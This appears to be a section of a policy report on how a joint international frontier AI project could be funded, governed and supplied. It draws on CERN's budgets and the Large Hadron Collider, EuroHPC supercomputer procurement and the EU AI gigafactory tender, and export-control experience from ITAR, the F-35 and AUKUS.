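| Germany | 2,553 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 251.9 |
| Britain | 1,968 | 15.8% | 15.1% | 185.7 |
| All members | 12,423 | 100% | 100% | 1,232.1 |

The council can lower a poorer member's share and cap a rich one's. Germany pays the largest share, and it is below 25 per cent, so a cap at that level would change nothing at CERN today. It would matter in a joint AI project that included the United States, whose economy is somewhat larger than those of CERN's 25 members combined. Under the formula, the United States would owe more than half of the budget. With a 25 per cent cap, the other members' contributions would have to rise by well over half.

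The formula spares CERN a yearly argument over who pays what. The council approved the shares for 2027 to confirm "the correctness of the calculation", according to CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026). Members pay half by 10 February and half by 10 June. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, so it gains less by waiting.

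### Spending without a new vote

Each year the director-general draws up a plan for the next five years. The plan is not a five-year grant. In June 2026 the council approved the draft budget for 2027 and the overall strategy, but only "took note" of the resources planned up to 2031.

Managers get more security once an individual project is approved. Under CERN's financial rules (CERN, 2017), the director-general may commit money to an approved project up to its full "cost to completion", even if the members fail to adopt a budget on time. Until they adopt one, the director-general may spend a quarter of the previous year's operating budget each quarter on day-to-day operations. Unspent project money carries over to the next year.

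The 2017 rules let the director-general move resources between activities within the approved total, although transfers between budget headings need the Finance Committee's consent. The director-general has to justify major changes to the members on scientific or technical grounds.

The account of the division of powers below also draws on the Finance Committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022) and on the contract limits given in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*, which Hartley wrote as head of the department responsible for purchasing.

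| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Moving resources between activities | Director-general |
| Competitive contracts below 1.5 million francs | Director-general |
| Larger contracts, and those above 200,000 francs without competition | Finance Committee |
| When members pay | Finance Committee |
| Budget, new projects, long-term loans, pay scales | Council, on the Finance Committee's advice |

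If a large contract can't wait for the next meeting, the committee can approve it in writing. The committee can recommend a budget only if members that pay 70 per cent of the contributions support it, so Germany and Britain, which held up the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, can still block a recommendation together.

### What a single site adds

The collider needed 1,232 large superconducting magnets to bend its beams. Three companies, in France, Italy and Germany, made them between 2001 and 2006 under CERN's supervision. ITER similarly divided its vacuum vessel between Europe and South Korea, but the three magnet companies worked to one design and answered to one customer. CERN bought the superconducting cable for all three and tested the finished magnets before installing them.

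A customer with cash can also change suppliers. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* describes several cases from the collider's current upgrade. When a contract for cooling lines fell behind, CERN invited bids for extra production capacity. When the company assembling some complex circuits stopped work, CERN dealt directly with that company's subcontractor and found other firms to assemble them. Contracts for detector modules let CERN shift orders between suppliers.

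Staying in one place also lets CERN reuse old tunnels and machines. The collider occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN dug in the 1980s for an earlier accelerator, and its protons still pass through a machine from 1959. An AI project couldn't keep its chips for decades, but it could keep the building, the cooling, the operating staff and the grid connection. Since a large connection can take several years to obtain, a second generation of chips at the same site should take much less time to bring into use than the first.

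### The Large Hadron Collider's cost and schedule

The council's two-stage plan of 1994 allowed for contributions from non-members. Japan made the first pledge in 1995. India, Russia and Canada followed, and in 1997 the United States promised 531 million dollars for the collider and its detectors. By December 1996 the prospects for this money were already good enough for the council to approve construction in a single stage. But Germany was still paying for reunification and wanted to contribute less, and the council cut all the members' contributions at the same meeting. CERN therefore had to plan on borrowing, with almost nothing in reserve.

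| Year of plan | Planned start | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004, at reduced energy | |
| 1996 | 2005, at full energy | Non-members' contributions |
| 2002 | 2007 | Higher costs and a smaller budget |
| 2007 | 2008 | Faults during installation |
| 2008 | 2009 | Failed connection between magnets |

In 2001 a review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than the approved 2.6 billion, an overrun of 18 per cent. The magnets accounted for 180 million of the overrun. The members did not raise their contributions. CERN cut other research, moved staff to the collider, postponed the start by two years and, in December 2002, borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank. Management could do much of this because it had the authority to redirect CERN's money and staff, though other physicists lost projects as a result.

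CERN could borrow because its costs would fall once construction ended, leaving it cheaper years in which to repay the loan. A frontier lab could not safely do the same if it had to pay for a more expensive model every year.

The technical failures show why control over the parts mattered. In March 2007, supports broke during a pressure test on magnets that Fermilab, an American laboratory, had contributed in kind. Engineers found a way to make the repair in the tunnel, and the delay was months rather than years. Then, on 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round the machine, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. The resulting arc pierced the helium enclosure, and the escaping gas pushed magnets off their supports.

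CERN removed 53 magnets, refurbished 16 of them and replaced the other 37 with spares. It did not need any government to agree to remake a part, and the collider was running again in November 2009, 14 months after the accident. But the research programme began in March 2010 at half the design energy, because CERN did not yet trust the remaining connections.

The collider started more than four years later than planned in 1996, while ITER's members expect first plasma 18 years after their original date. This comparison makes CERN's governance look somewhat better than it was, because CERN had half a century of experience with accelerators and already owned the tunnel, while ITER's members were building a new kind of machine on an empty site. But the 2001 crisis is fairly good evidence for funding a project in cash and giving it a strong director. CERN reorganized the whole laboratory around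 one project in little more than a year, without first negotiating which country would do less.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN still takes many years to decide on its next large machine. In 2020 its council called for a feasibility study of the Future Circular Collider, which would need a tunnel about 90 kilometres long. According to the European Physical Society, CERN and its partners published the study in March 2025 and the council reviewed it that November. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that on 22 May 2026 the council named a first version of the machine as its preferred next flagship project.

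That did not give CERN permission to build, as Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* explains, because management must first seek political support and funding. In June the council approved a further design phase, and in February 2027 it will hold a retreat in Tallinn to work out how the members should govern the project. At the current rate, a leading AI developer would release about 32 models in eight years, the time between the 2020 strategy and a decision in 2028.

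Some of this slowness is harmless, because physicists can use the existing collider until about 2040. The rest comes from the price of its successor, which CERN estimates at about 15 billion francs, or 12 years of the members' present contributions. Management therefore has to find money outside the regular budget. The director-general's powers help only after the members have agreed on how much to spend, and a joint frontier lab would have to ask its members for a larger amount almost every year.

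### Slow budgets, fixed pay and national returns

In 2010, CERN's members contributed 1,112 million Swiss francs. The 2026 total is 10.8 per cent higher, and nearly half of the increase comes from five countries that have joined since. For 2026, CERN's council raised contributions by 0.39 per cent to allow for changes in prices. If the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, it rises by the same 10.8 per cent in about six weeks.

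The budget calendar is slow as well. CERN's spending in December 2027 will follow a budget that the council approved in draft 18 months earlier. At the same growth rate, a training run would become 3.7 times as expensive in that time. The council can adopt a supplementary budget, but that takes another vote. CERN's steady income suits a joint research lab or computing facility much better than a frontier lab.

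Pay would be another difficulty. CERN's council sets salary scales on the Finance Committee's advice and reviews the staff's wider financial and social conditions every five years. It raised the scales by 1.21 per cent for 2025, according to CERN's *Annual adjustments to financial benefits with effect from 1 January 2025* (2024). In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth over 100 million dollars each, roughly what Spain pays CERN in a year. Few researchers command such sums, and CERN attracts excellent physicists on its own scales, but a physicist who wants to work on the largest collider has nowhere else to go. Chatham House warns that a public AI laboratory without access to the most capable systems may appeal less to researchers, and that it would need incentives competitive with private industry's.

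CERN's purchasing rules are strict for an organisation of its size. Until 2024, the Finance Committee had to approve competitive contracts above 750,000 francs. That limit dated from 1965, and Swiss prices had risen fivefold since then. CERN began work on raising its limits in 2022, and its council approved the change two years later. The new limit of 1.5 million francs is enough to buy a few dozen leading AI chips. ITER's management, though weaker in other ways, could sign contracts of up to 2.5 million, or 5 million for construction, according to a comparison by CERN (2024). A full CERN tender takes nine months on average. Finance Committee approval can add up to 12 weeks, according to CERN training slides.

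Members also want some of their money back as contracts. CERN tracks this with an industrial return coefficient, a country's share of the laboratory's purchases divided by its share of the contributions over four years. The target for supplies is 1. Britain pays 15.1 per cent of the budget, so its companies would need about 15 per cent of supply purchases to meet it. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* currently rates Britain and Germany as "poorly balanced".

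Companies from such countries get some help. Under the alignment rule, a bidder may cut its price to match the lowest offer and take the contract if at least 60 per cent of the goods come from a poorly balanced member (Pierlot, 2021). Since 2024, CERN may also restrict a tender to companies from the 12 members with the lowest returns, provided there is enough competition. These rules are a mild form of workshare, because no country has a guaranteed share and alignment does not raise the price. But nationality sometimes decides which supplier wins, and the lowest bidder can lose.

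An AI project would have trouble meeting such a target. Its largest purchases would be chips from American companies, which mostly have them made in Taiwan. Unless the United States or Taiwan belonged to the project, that money would go to non-members, and the members would probably compete harder for the remaining contracts, such as buildings and power equipment.

### The host's control of chips and weights

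CERN's members have little to fear from its hosts, Switzerland and France. The convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so the hosts cannot keep the knowledge to themselves. They do seem to gain commercially, since both rate as "well balanced" in supply contracts. If a host became hostile, the other members could lose a very expensive machine, but the host could hardly run it without them.

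The host of a joint AI project would have more to gain from breaking its promises than CERN's hosts do, because it could run the model alone. Its police could enter the building, its courts could order staff to hand over the weights, and its government could block exports of chips or cut off the power. Immunities like CERN's would make such intrusions illegal, but the host's own police would enforce them.

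Sharing a single site may still be safer than giving every member a copy of the weights. A single site has fewer entrances to guard, and members other than the host can keep their own inspectors there. The council could also expel a member without losing part of the machine, whereas ITER still depends on Russian components. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

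To guard against being shut out, the members could keep a second copy of the weights in another country, with enough chips there to run the model. This would weaken the host's hold over the project, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal from.

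## Public procurement and Europe's AI supercomputers

CERN buys under rules that its own council wrote. But a joint AI project founded under EU law, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends, would have to follow the EU's public procurement rules, which govern purchases by public bodies. EuroHPC has bought supercomputers under these rules for years, and its record is probably the best evidence of how long a group of European governments needs to obtain thousands of AI chips.

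### The steps of a public purchase

A 2014 EU directive sets the procurement rules for national authorities. EuroHPC is an EU body and follows the EU's Financial Regulation instead, but the steps are much the same.

The buyer first writes a specification, which must describe the performance required. It normally may not name a brand, because an official could otherwise tailor the text to a favoured company. A laboratory whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips can ask for them by name if it justifies this. The buyer then publishes a call for bids across the EU, so that companies in every country hear of the contract at the same time. Under the directive, they usually have at least 30 days to apply.

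For complicated purchases, the buyer can hold a competitive dialogue. The buyer discusses possible designs in confidence with the candidates, normally at least three, and asks for final bids once it knows what it wants. This suits supercomputers, since manufacturers know more than the buyer about the chips they will be selling in two years. But the law sets no time limit for the dialogue, which can go on for months.

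The buyer compares the bids on criteria it published in advance, such as price, speed and energy use, so it can't change them later to suit a favourite. It tells the losers why they lost and then waits at least ten days before signing. This standstill gives them time to challenge the award while a court can still stop it easily. In a national purchase, a challenge normally blocks the signature until the review body has at least ruled on whether the buyer may proceed. A company that challenges EuroHPC must sue in the EU's General Court, where the purchase can continue during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

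After the contract is signed, the supplier delivers and installs the machine, and the buyer tests it before accepting it and paying the final instalment. Without these tests, taxpayers might pay in full for a machine that never reaches the promised speed.

The compulsory waits in an ordinary two-stage tender are fairly short. Companies get 30 days to apply and 30 to bid, and a ten-day standstill before the contract is signed brings the total to 70 days. Buyers spend most of the process writing the specification, talking to bidders, comparing offers and getting approval.

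### What EuroHPC adds

Before EuroHPC can buy a supercomputer, it has to choose a host. National computing centres apply, backed by their governments' promises of money, a building and electricity. Experts rank the applications, and EuroHPC's governing board chooses the host. EuroHPC and the chosen centre then negotiate a hosting agreement on who owns, runs and pays for the machine. The board also has to approve the tender for the machine and the winning bid. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, and the host state and its partners pay the rest. For JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, the EU provided half of about 500 million euros, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided a quarter each.

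Each approval gives governments a chance to disagree about more than price and speed. In 2021 EuroHPC cancelled its tender for MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, after governments had reportedly split between a bid from IBM and Lenovo and one from the French company Atos. The disagreement was about industrial policy, but procurement law required EuroHPC to run a new tender. It signed with Atos in June 2022, about a year after the cancellation.

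### Four timelines

The table covers two supercomputers and two larger programmes, the AI Factories and the gigafactories. For the supercomputers, the count starts when the board chose the site, and for the programmes, it starts when the Commission announced them.

| Project | Starting point | Call for bids | Contract or award | Operation | Months from start to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
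| JUPITER | June 2022 | January 2023 | October 2023 | September 2025 | 39 |
| Alice Recoque | June 2023 | autumn 2024 | November 2025 | 2027 (planned) | 43 to 54 |
| AI Factories | January 2024 | September 2024 | December 2024 (first seven) | April 2025, on existing machines | 15 |
| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | July 2026 | 2027 (planned) | mid-2028 (original plan) | about 40 |

JUPITER's contract specified about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which contain the same generation of GPU as the H100 of 2022. When the German chancellor opened the machine in September 2025, Nvidia had been selling the next generation, Blackwell, for most of a year, and each Blackwell GPU does more than twice as much arithmetic per second in AI training. xAI's Memphis site also used the 2022 generation, but it had about four times as many GPUs and was running a year earlier.

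JUPITER still ranks fifth on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list is a poor guide to capacity for AI training, because it ranks machines by their speed at more precise arithmetic than AI needs and omits most companies' AI clusters.

EuroHPC chose a chip that was not yet on sale, AMD's MI430X, for its Alice Recoque supercomputer near Paris. The machine is due in 2027, the same year AMD plans to release its next series, so it should open at most one generation behind, even though its purchase took longer than JUPITER's. Ordering a future chip limits how outdated the machine will be, but the buyer then depends on the chipmaker's schedule as well as its own.

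### AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre that offers computing time, data and advice to AI companies and researchers. The Commission proposed the programme in January 2024. EuroHPC's founding regulation did not cover it, so the EU had to amend the regulation first, which took until the summer. EuroHPC opened the competition for hosts that September, according to its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024). Three months later it chose the first seven hosts, in a round worth 1.5 billion euros. It then expected a second wave of offers to host on 1 February, according to Innovation News Network's *EuroHPC unveils €1.5bn funding for Europe’s first AI factories*. There are now 19 AI Factories.

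The first factories could start serving customers in the spring of 2025 because several already had a supercomputer, but the hardware was old. LUMI in Finland uses AMD chips from 2021, and Leonardo in Italy uses a version of an Nvidia chip from 2020, two generations before Blackwell. Such chips are still useful to a small company adapting an existing model. New machines for the factories have to go through the full procurement process.

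### The gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as sites large enough to train frontier models. By June, companies and governments had sent in 76 non-binding proposals. The EU then took about six months to change EuroHPC's regulation again, and EuroHPC took six more to publish a call for up to seven sites, on 30 July 2026. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, as Stan reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

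According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC and the participating states will jointly buy computing time from the consortia that build the sites, so governments will not own the chips. This should help with ageing hardware, since private operators can choose their chips late and bear the loss if they choose badly. The call also sets the minimum size as a multiple of the number of processors in today's largest AI Factories, which seems to leave bidders free to install newer models. But if a consortium chose its chips on the day of the call and opened in mid-2028, Nvidia would probably have released two new generations in between.

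Bidders have to raise most of the money before they can sell any computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a European think tank's analysis of the tender documents, reports that the EU will commit to purchases worth at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that states must at least match this. The Commission puts the total investment at four to five billion euros or more per site. If computing equipment made up four billion of that, the EU could commit up to 680 million per site, or nearly 4.8 billion for seven sites. It has committed one billion so far. Another four billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, starting in 2028, which governments have yet to adopt.

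Portugal's bid for a site at Sines illustrates the gap. The government has offered up to 200 million euros for computing time, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). This would guarantee the operator up to 400 million euros in sales, about a tenth of the lowest investment estimate. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told reporters that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

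The deadline has already moved twice. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed it from 12 November to 3 December because no bids had arrived. On its own, the lack of bids is weak evidence about demand, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027. The notice, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), explains that states needed time to "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments". Anyone with a draft or finished bid in the system had to enter it again because of the change.

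Companies are still forming consortia. On 16 November Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a bid for a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The firms had not yet chosen the Swedish site. The other lot's deadline passed on 3 December, and EuroHPC has apparently not yet announced how many bids it received.

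According to the original timetable in EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), EuroHPC would make its awards by early 2027, and each site would open within 18 months of signing its contract. Euronews gave mid-2028 as the target. If evaluating the postponed lot takes three months, the winners can sign in about May 2027, and their sites may not open until late 2028.

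### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission has also moved much faster. On 13 February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model. Applications closed on 13 April (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and on 19 June the Commission named the winner, EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The selection process took 126 days, during which OpenAI released two new leading models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

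According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. It must train an open model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the model should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The Commission suggested a "mixture-of-experts" design, which needs less computing because it uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that EUROPA's model will cover all 24 official EU languages.

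Domyn, the consortium leader, has relevant experience. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models with up to 355 billion parameters. But parameter count is a weak measure of a model's capability. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded 400 billion parameters in July 2024, and smaller models have since outperformed it.

EuroHPC's supercomputers have roughly 55,000 GPUs in total, so 2.5 per cent is about 1,400 GPUs running all year, or 12 million GPU-hours. At the H100's speed, and with the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, that would allow about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a sixth of a run of 10²⁶ operations, and it is probably an overestimate because many of the GPUs are older than the H100. EUROPA's experiments would also have to fit within this allowance. Domyn may have other resources, since it is building its own supercomputer with Nvidia and the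 United Arab Emirates, according to Domyn (2026).

The allocation is still much larger than the prize in an earlier EU competition. LUMI's *AI Grand Challenge winners* reports that four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours and one million euros in that competition. If EUROPA uses its full year, it will finish in mid-2027 at the earliest. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about four more leading models in a year.

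The challenge was quick because the Commission was giving away time on machines that EuroHPC already had. It needed no new law, site, grid connection, private investors or chip supply contract. A joint AI project could award research grants just as quickly if it kept some computing capacity in reserve, but somebody would have to buy that capacity first.

### How much of the delay comes from procurement law

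JUPITER's tender took about eight and a half months from call to contract, or 22 per cent of the project's 39 months. The hosting agreement and preparations took the seven months before the tender, and manufacturing, building and installation took the 23 months after it. For Alice Recoque, more than a year passed between the choice of site and the call, and the tender also took more than a year.

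The tender has taken up an even smaller share of the gigafactories' time. The table assumes three months to evaluate the postponed bids and sign contracts, and the full 18 months for construction.

| Stage | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to draft law | 5 | Political planning and talks with companies |
| Draft law to adoption | 6 | Legislation |
| Adoption to call | 6½ | Writing the tender and collecting national pledges |
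| Original bidding period | 3½ | Procurement |
| Postponement to February 2027 | 3 | Mostly national budgets |
| Evaluation and signature | 3 | Procurement |
| Construction | 18 | Building, power, chips and finance |

Bidding and evaluation account for six and a half of the 45 months, about a seventh. If all the time spent preparing the call also counts as procurement, the share rises to 29 per cent. Procurement overlaps with other work, because bidders use the same months to write their bids, look for investors and secure electricity. The call requires evidence of sufficient power, and a site without a grid connection could easily need more than 18 months to get one.

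The planned construction time is not especially slow, since even at Abilene the first chips took about a year to arrive. The larger difference is that private developers can place orders without waiting for a change in EU law, several national budgets and then a tender.

Raising private money could cause the longest delay. Open Future notes that bidders have to show evidence of future customers, and that the tender allows those customers to be large foreign technology companies. Such customers would make a site easier to finance, but they would also use capacity that the EU wants for European developers. Governments could avoid this conflict by committing to buy more of the capacity themselves, if their budgets allowed it.

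No auditor seems to have examined how quickly EuroHPC makes its purchases. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission's wider AI policy for poor coordination, weak monitoring and a lack of investment with clear targets, as Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy* reported. The court's *2026+ Work Programme* lists two relevant reports for 2027. One will assess whether EU spending on supercomputers and data centres helps the AI industry, and the other whether joint undertakings such as EuroHPC attract enough money from states and companies.

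### Ways to buy faster

A framework contract lets a public body hold one competition and then place several orders under the agreed terms, usually for up to four years. Repeat orders can take only weeks. But the buyer must state a maximum value at the start, which would have to be very high for a frontier project. If a project spent one billion euros in the first year and its costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would need 23 billion over four years (1 + 2.4 + 5.8 + 13.8). A ceiling of four billion would run out early in the third year. The gigafactory tender uses framework contracts and has two development phases, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

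Options to upgrade serve a similar purpose. Without one, a buyer can add to a signed contract only in limited circumstances, and generally by no more than half of its original value. A buyer who wanted to double an order of chips would probably need a new tender. If the original call had clearly described an option to do so, the buyer could use it at once. The contract can also let the supplier deliver a newer chip at the same price, provided it meets the promised performance. Upgrades also save building work. EuroHPC has added a new section, LISA, to Leonardo, which opened in 2022, and LISA entered the TOP500 this November.

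Renting from an existing data centre avoids construction. A public body still has to put a large rental contract out to tender, but it can start training soon after signing and move to newer chips when the contract ends. The gigafactories offer only part of this benefit, because governments are renting from sites that are not yet built. Renting usually costs more over several years, and the data centre's owner would have physical access to the machines that hold the model weights.

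EU law has exceptions for emergencies, but they are narrow. A buyer can negotiate directly with a supplier if events it could not have foreseen leave no time for a tender. Many governments bought masks and ventilators this way in 2020. A joint AI project would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen the next generation of chips. It might have a better case if a cyberattack destroyed its main computing centre. For ordinary urgency, the directive lets buyers cut the bidding period to about two weeks, which saves little time if the evaluation takes months.

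The EU's treaties also let governments bypass normal tendering to protect essential security interests, mainly for weapons and secret information. Judges interpret this exception narrowly. A laboratory developing military AI might qualify, but one that promised open models for businesses and universities probably would not.

A treaty organisation can adopt its own purchasing rules, as CERN and the European Space Agency have done, and the EU directive does not apply to contracts under those rules. Such rules don't guarantee speed, since CERN's full tenders take nine months on average, slightly longer than JUPITER's. The founders of a joint AI project would have to design their rules for speed, for example by letting the director-general buy or rent chips at market prices within an approved budget and having auditors check the purchases afterwards. This would give losing bidders less protection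 and make corruption harder to prevent, so the members would need to trust both the director-general and the auditors.

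## Secrecy and limits on sharing technology

Engineers on a joint project may need a government's permission before they can explain sensitive technology to one another. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons and some rockets and spacecraft, count a technical conversation with a foreign engineer as an export. An American company needs a State Department licence before it ships a controlled part or sends a drawing. Before its engineers can advise a foreign partner, it usually needs a Technical Assistance Agreement, which the partner must sign and the State Department must approve.

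### Space projects with American partners

Either approval can take six months, according to *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General. A rainfall satellite mission that NASA led with Japan had 20 to 30 of these agreements, and the James Webb Space Telescope had more than 200. Companies can apply for many at once, so the waits overlap, but a new question or partner can start another wait. On three missions, NASA's staff knew how to fix a partner's faulty hardware, but the rules kept them from telling the partner how.

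Confusion about the rules also does harm. In 2005 the main instrument of Astro-E2, a Japanese-American X-ray satellite, failed about three weeks after launch. According to NASA's investigators, one contributing cause was poor data sharing, which happened mainly because staff had misunderstood what ITAR allowed.

On the space station, the export control agreements themselves caused problems. SpaceNews reported in 2007 that each American company wrote its own, and that some would have overridden the European Space Agency's (ESA's) legal immunity. Others covered only the countries where ESA's station staff worked, which would have barred those staff from discussing the work with their headquarters in Paris. Even a change of address could take months to approve. Jacobs and See (2004), in *Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation from the International Space Station*,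 called export control "potentially a huge Program overhead" and reported that ESA's refusal to sign had caused numerous delays.

Before Europe's first cargo ship flew, NASA worked around the export rules by relying more on its own civil servants, whom the rules allowed to speak more freely than contractors (Berger, 2007, *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission*). ESA's export-control specialist, André Farand, told SpaceNews that he knew of no major delivery that ESA's refusals had substantially delayed. Export rules therefore wasted a good deal of effort on the station but probably explain little of its lateness.

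Narrowing the list of controlled items makes technology easier to share. In 2013 the United States began moving many civilian satellites and parts to less strict rules, and within a year the number of licences in the affected categories fell by 64 per cent. The Webb telescope stayed under ITAR, however, because some of the technology in its main mirror had military uses.

### The F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that eight other countries helped to develop, paying about 11 per cent of the cost. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition*, a 2003 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the programme needed more than 400 export approvals in its first phase and that managers expected over 1,000 in the next. For *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (2011), Moore, Ito and colleagues questioned 16 British participants from companies and government. The table combines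 their answers with the figures for NASA and assumes, as before, a new leading AI model every 90 days.

| Approval | Reported time | Leading models from one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or advice agreement, NASA projects | up to 6 months | 2 |
| Typical British request, F-35 | 6 to 9 months | 2 or 3 |
| New supplier, F-35 | 9 to 12 months | 3 or 4 |
| Workshops with suppliers, F-35 | no answer after 14 to 16 months | about 5 |
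| Fast-track agreement, F-35 | about 5 days | 0 |

One British company waited for a supplier to rebuild after a fire because it expected that getting a new supplier approved would be more trouble. Another had to redesign a component, and waiting for approvals added a year of work and tens of millions of dollars. The delays seldom ended in a refusal, and one company had never been refused.

These are anecdotes from a small group, and some participants found it hard to separate the effect of ITAR from the ordinary difficulties of a complex project. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that American rules had caused major delays. The industry participants averaged 6.0 and the officials 5.3. The industry participants agreed more strongly, averaging 8.2, that the rules had kept them from getting technical data they needed.

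Nationality rules made staffing harder. One company employed people of 53 nationalities and had to list them all for the American authorities, although it said British law barred it from asking job applicants where they came from. Another assigned staff from certain countries to other work because it assumed the American authorities would not approve them. At one meeting, the organisers asked everyone on a British team except its one American member to leave.

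The programme also kept separate stores of data. Partners could read most unclassified documents in the programme office's database, but some were for Americans only. The main contractor, Lockheed Martin, gave partners narrower access to its own database. Someone had to sort the data by who could see it. One participant said meetings without the restricted data were "almost pointless".

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) found that only 3 of the 46 eligible American companies had tried the fast track in the last row of the table. The fast track covered only simple, non-sensitive items, and officials said that many companies avoided it because of the cost and effort of the required record-keeping and data security. Officials had more success with screening applications on arrival and clearing the simple ones in two to five days.

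Governments also withheld technology they had paid to develop. In 2006 Britain warned that it might not join the F-35's production phase without control over its own aircraft. George Bush and Tony Blair then promised it "operational sovereignty", including the ability to upgrade the planes, FlightGlobal reported. But in late 2009 the Pentagon said it would not give any of the eight partners the source code, the human-readable form of the aircraft's software, according to *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, a Reuters story reposted on a pilots' forum. European governments, in turn, hesitated to share details of their missiles with the United States. British companies also feared that technology they brought to the project would fall under ITAR and become harder to sell elsewhere.

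The partners ended up with different levels of access. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Britain and Australia could change the data their aircraft use to recognise threats more freely than Italy, the Netherlands or Norway could, and that they do this at a laboratory in the United States (transcript in *The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). Britain can choose when to install upgrades but does not produce the full software itself, according to UK Defence Journal. A joint AI project could copy this arrangement by letting members adapt a finished model to their own needs without giving them its weights or training methods. This would avoid arguments over each request, but members with less access might be less willing to pay.

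### AUKUS and its licence exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. In 2024 they removed many of the licence requirements for sharing military technology with one another. The American rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), lets approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange goods and advice covered by US arms export regulations (ITAR) without a licence, unless the item is on an Excluded Technology List. It also allows some transfers of classified items to Australians and Britons who hold a second nationality. The community of approved users opened on 2 September 2024, according to the British government's notice *AUKUS* (2026).

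More than 700 Australian and British organisations have joined, according to PRIA's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, a summary of the final rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects more licence-free trade now that the rule explicitly covers government departments. Users still have to check the list of approved recipients each time they use the exemption.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much time the AUKUS licence exemption saves, but there are reasons to expect the saving to be modest. An American official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales, and in January 2026 the State Department was not changing that process, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 had already exempted some trade with Britain and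 Australia, yet the three governments still thought they needed a new exemption. In August 2026, the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* still called for "faster, more predictable transfers".

The exemption is nevertheless the best precedent for a joint AI project, because it approves people and organisations once instead of reviewing each exchange. Three of the world's closest allies took three years to introduce it, long enough for a leading AI developer to release about 12 models. A joint project would need to include such an exemption in its founding agreement.

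### Trade secrets and model weights

US export rules could also cover AI models. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The next administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A later government could bring it back, and a project with sites in several countries would then need a licence or an exemption to move its model between them.

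Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Better methods save so much computing that a developer gains a large cost advantage by keeping a good one secret. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company could not safely explain its methods to delegates from ten ministries. A confidentiality clause in the treaty would not be enough. Jacobs and See found that some space station partners had accepted such clauses but never required their contractors to agree to them.

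Researchers can remember methods and take them elsewhere, but a model's weights have to be copied as a file. The largest Llama 3.1 model's weights are 405 billion numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy them in under two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

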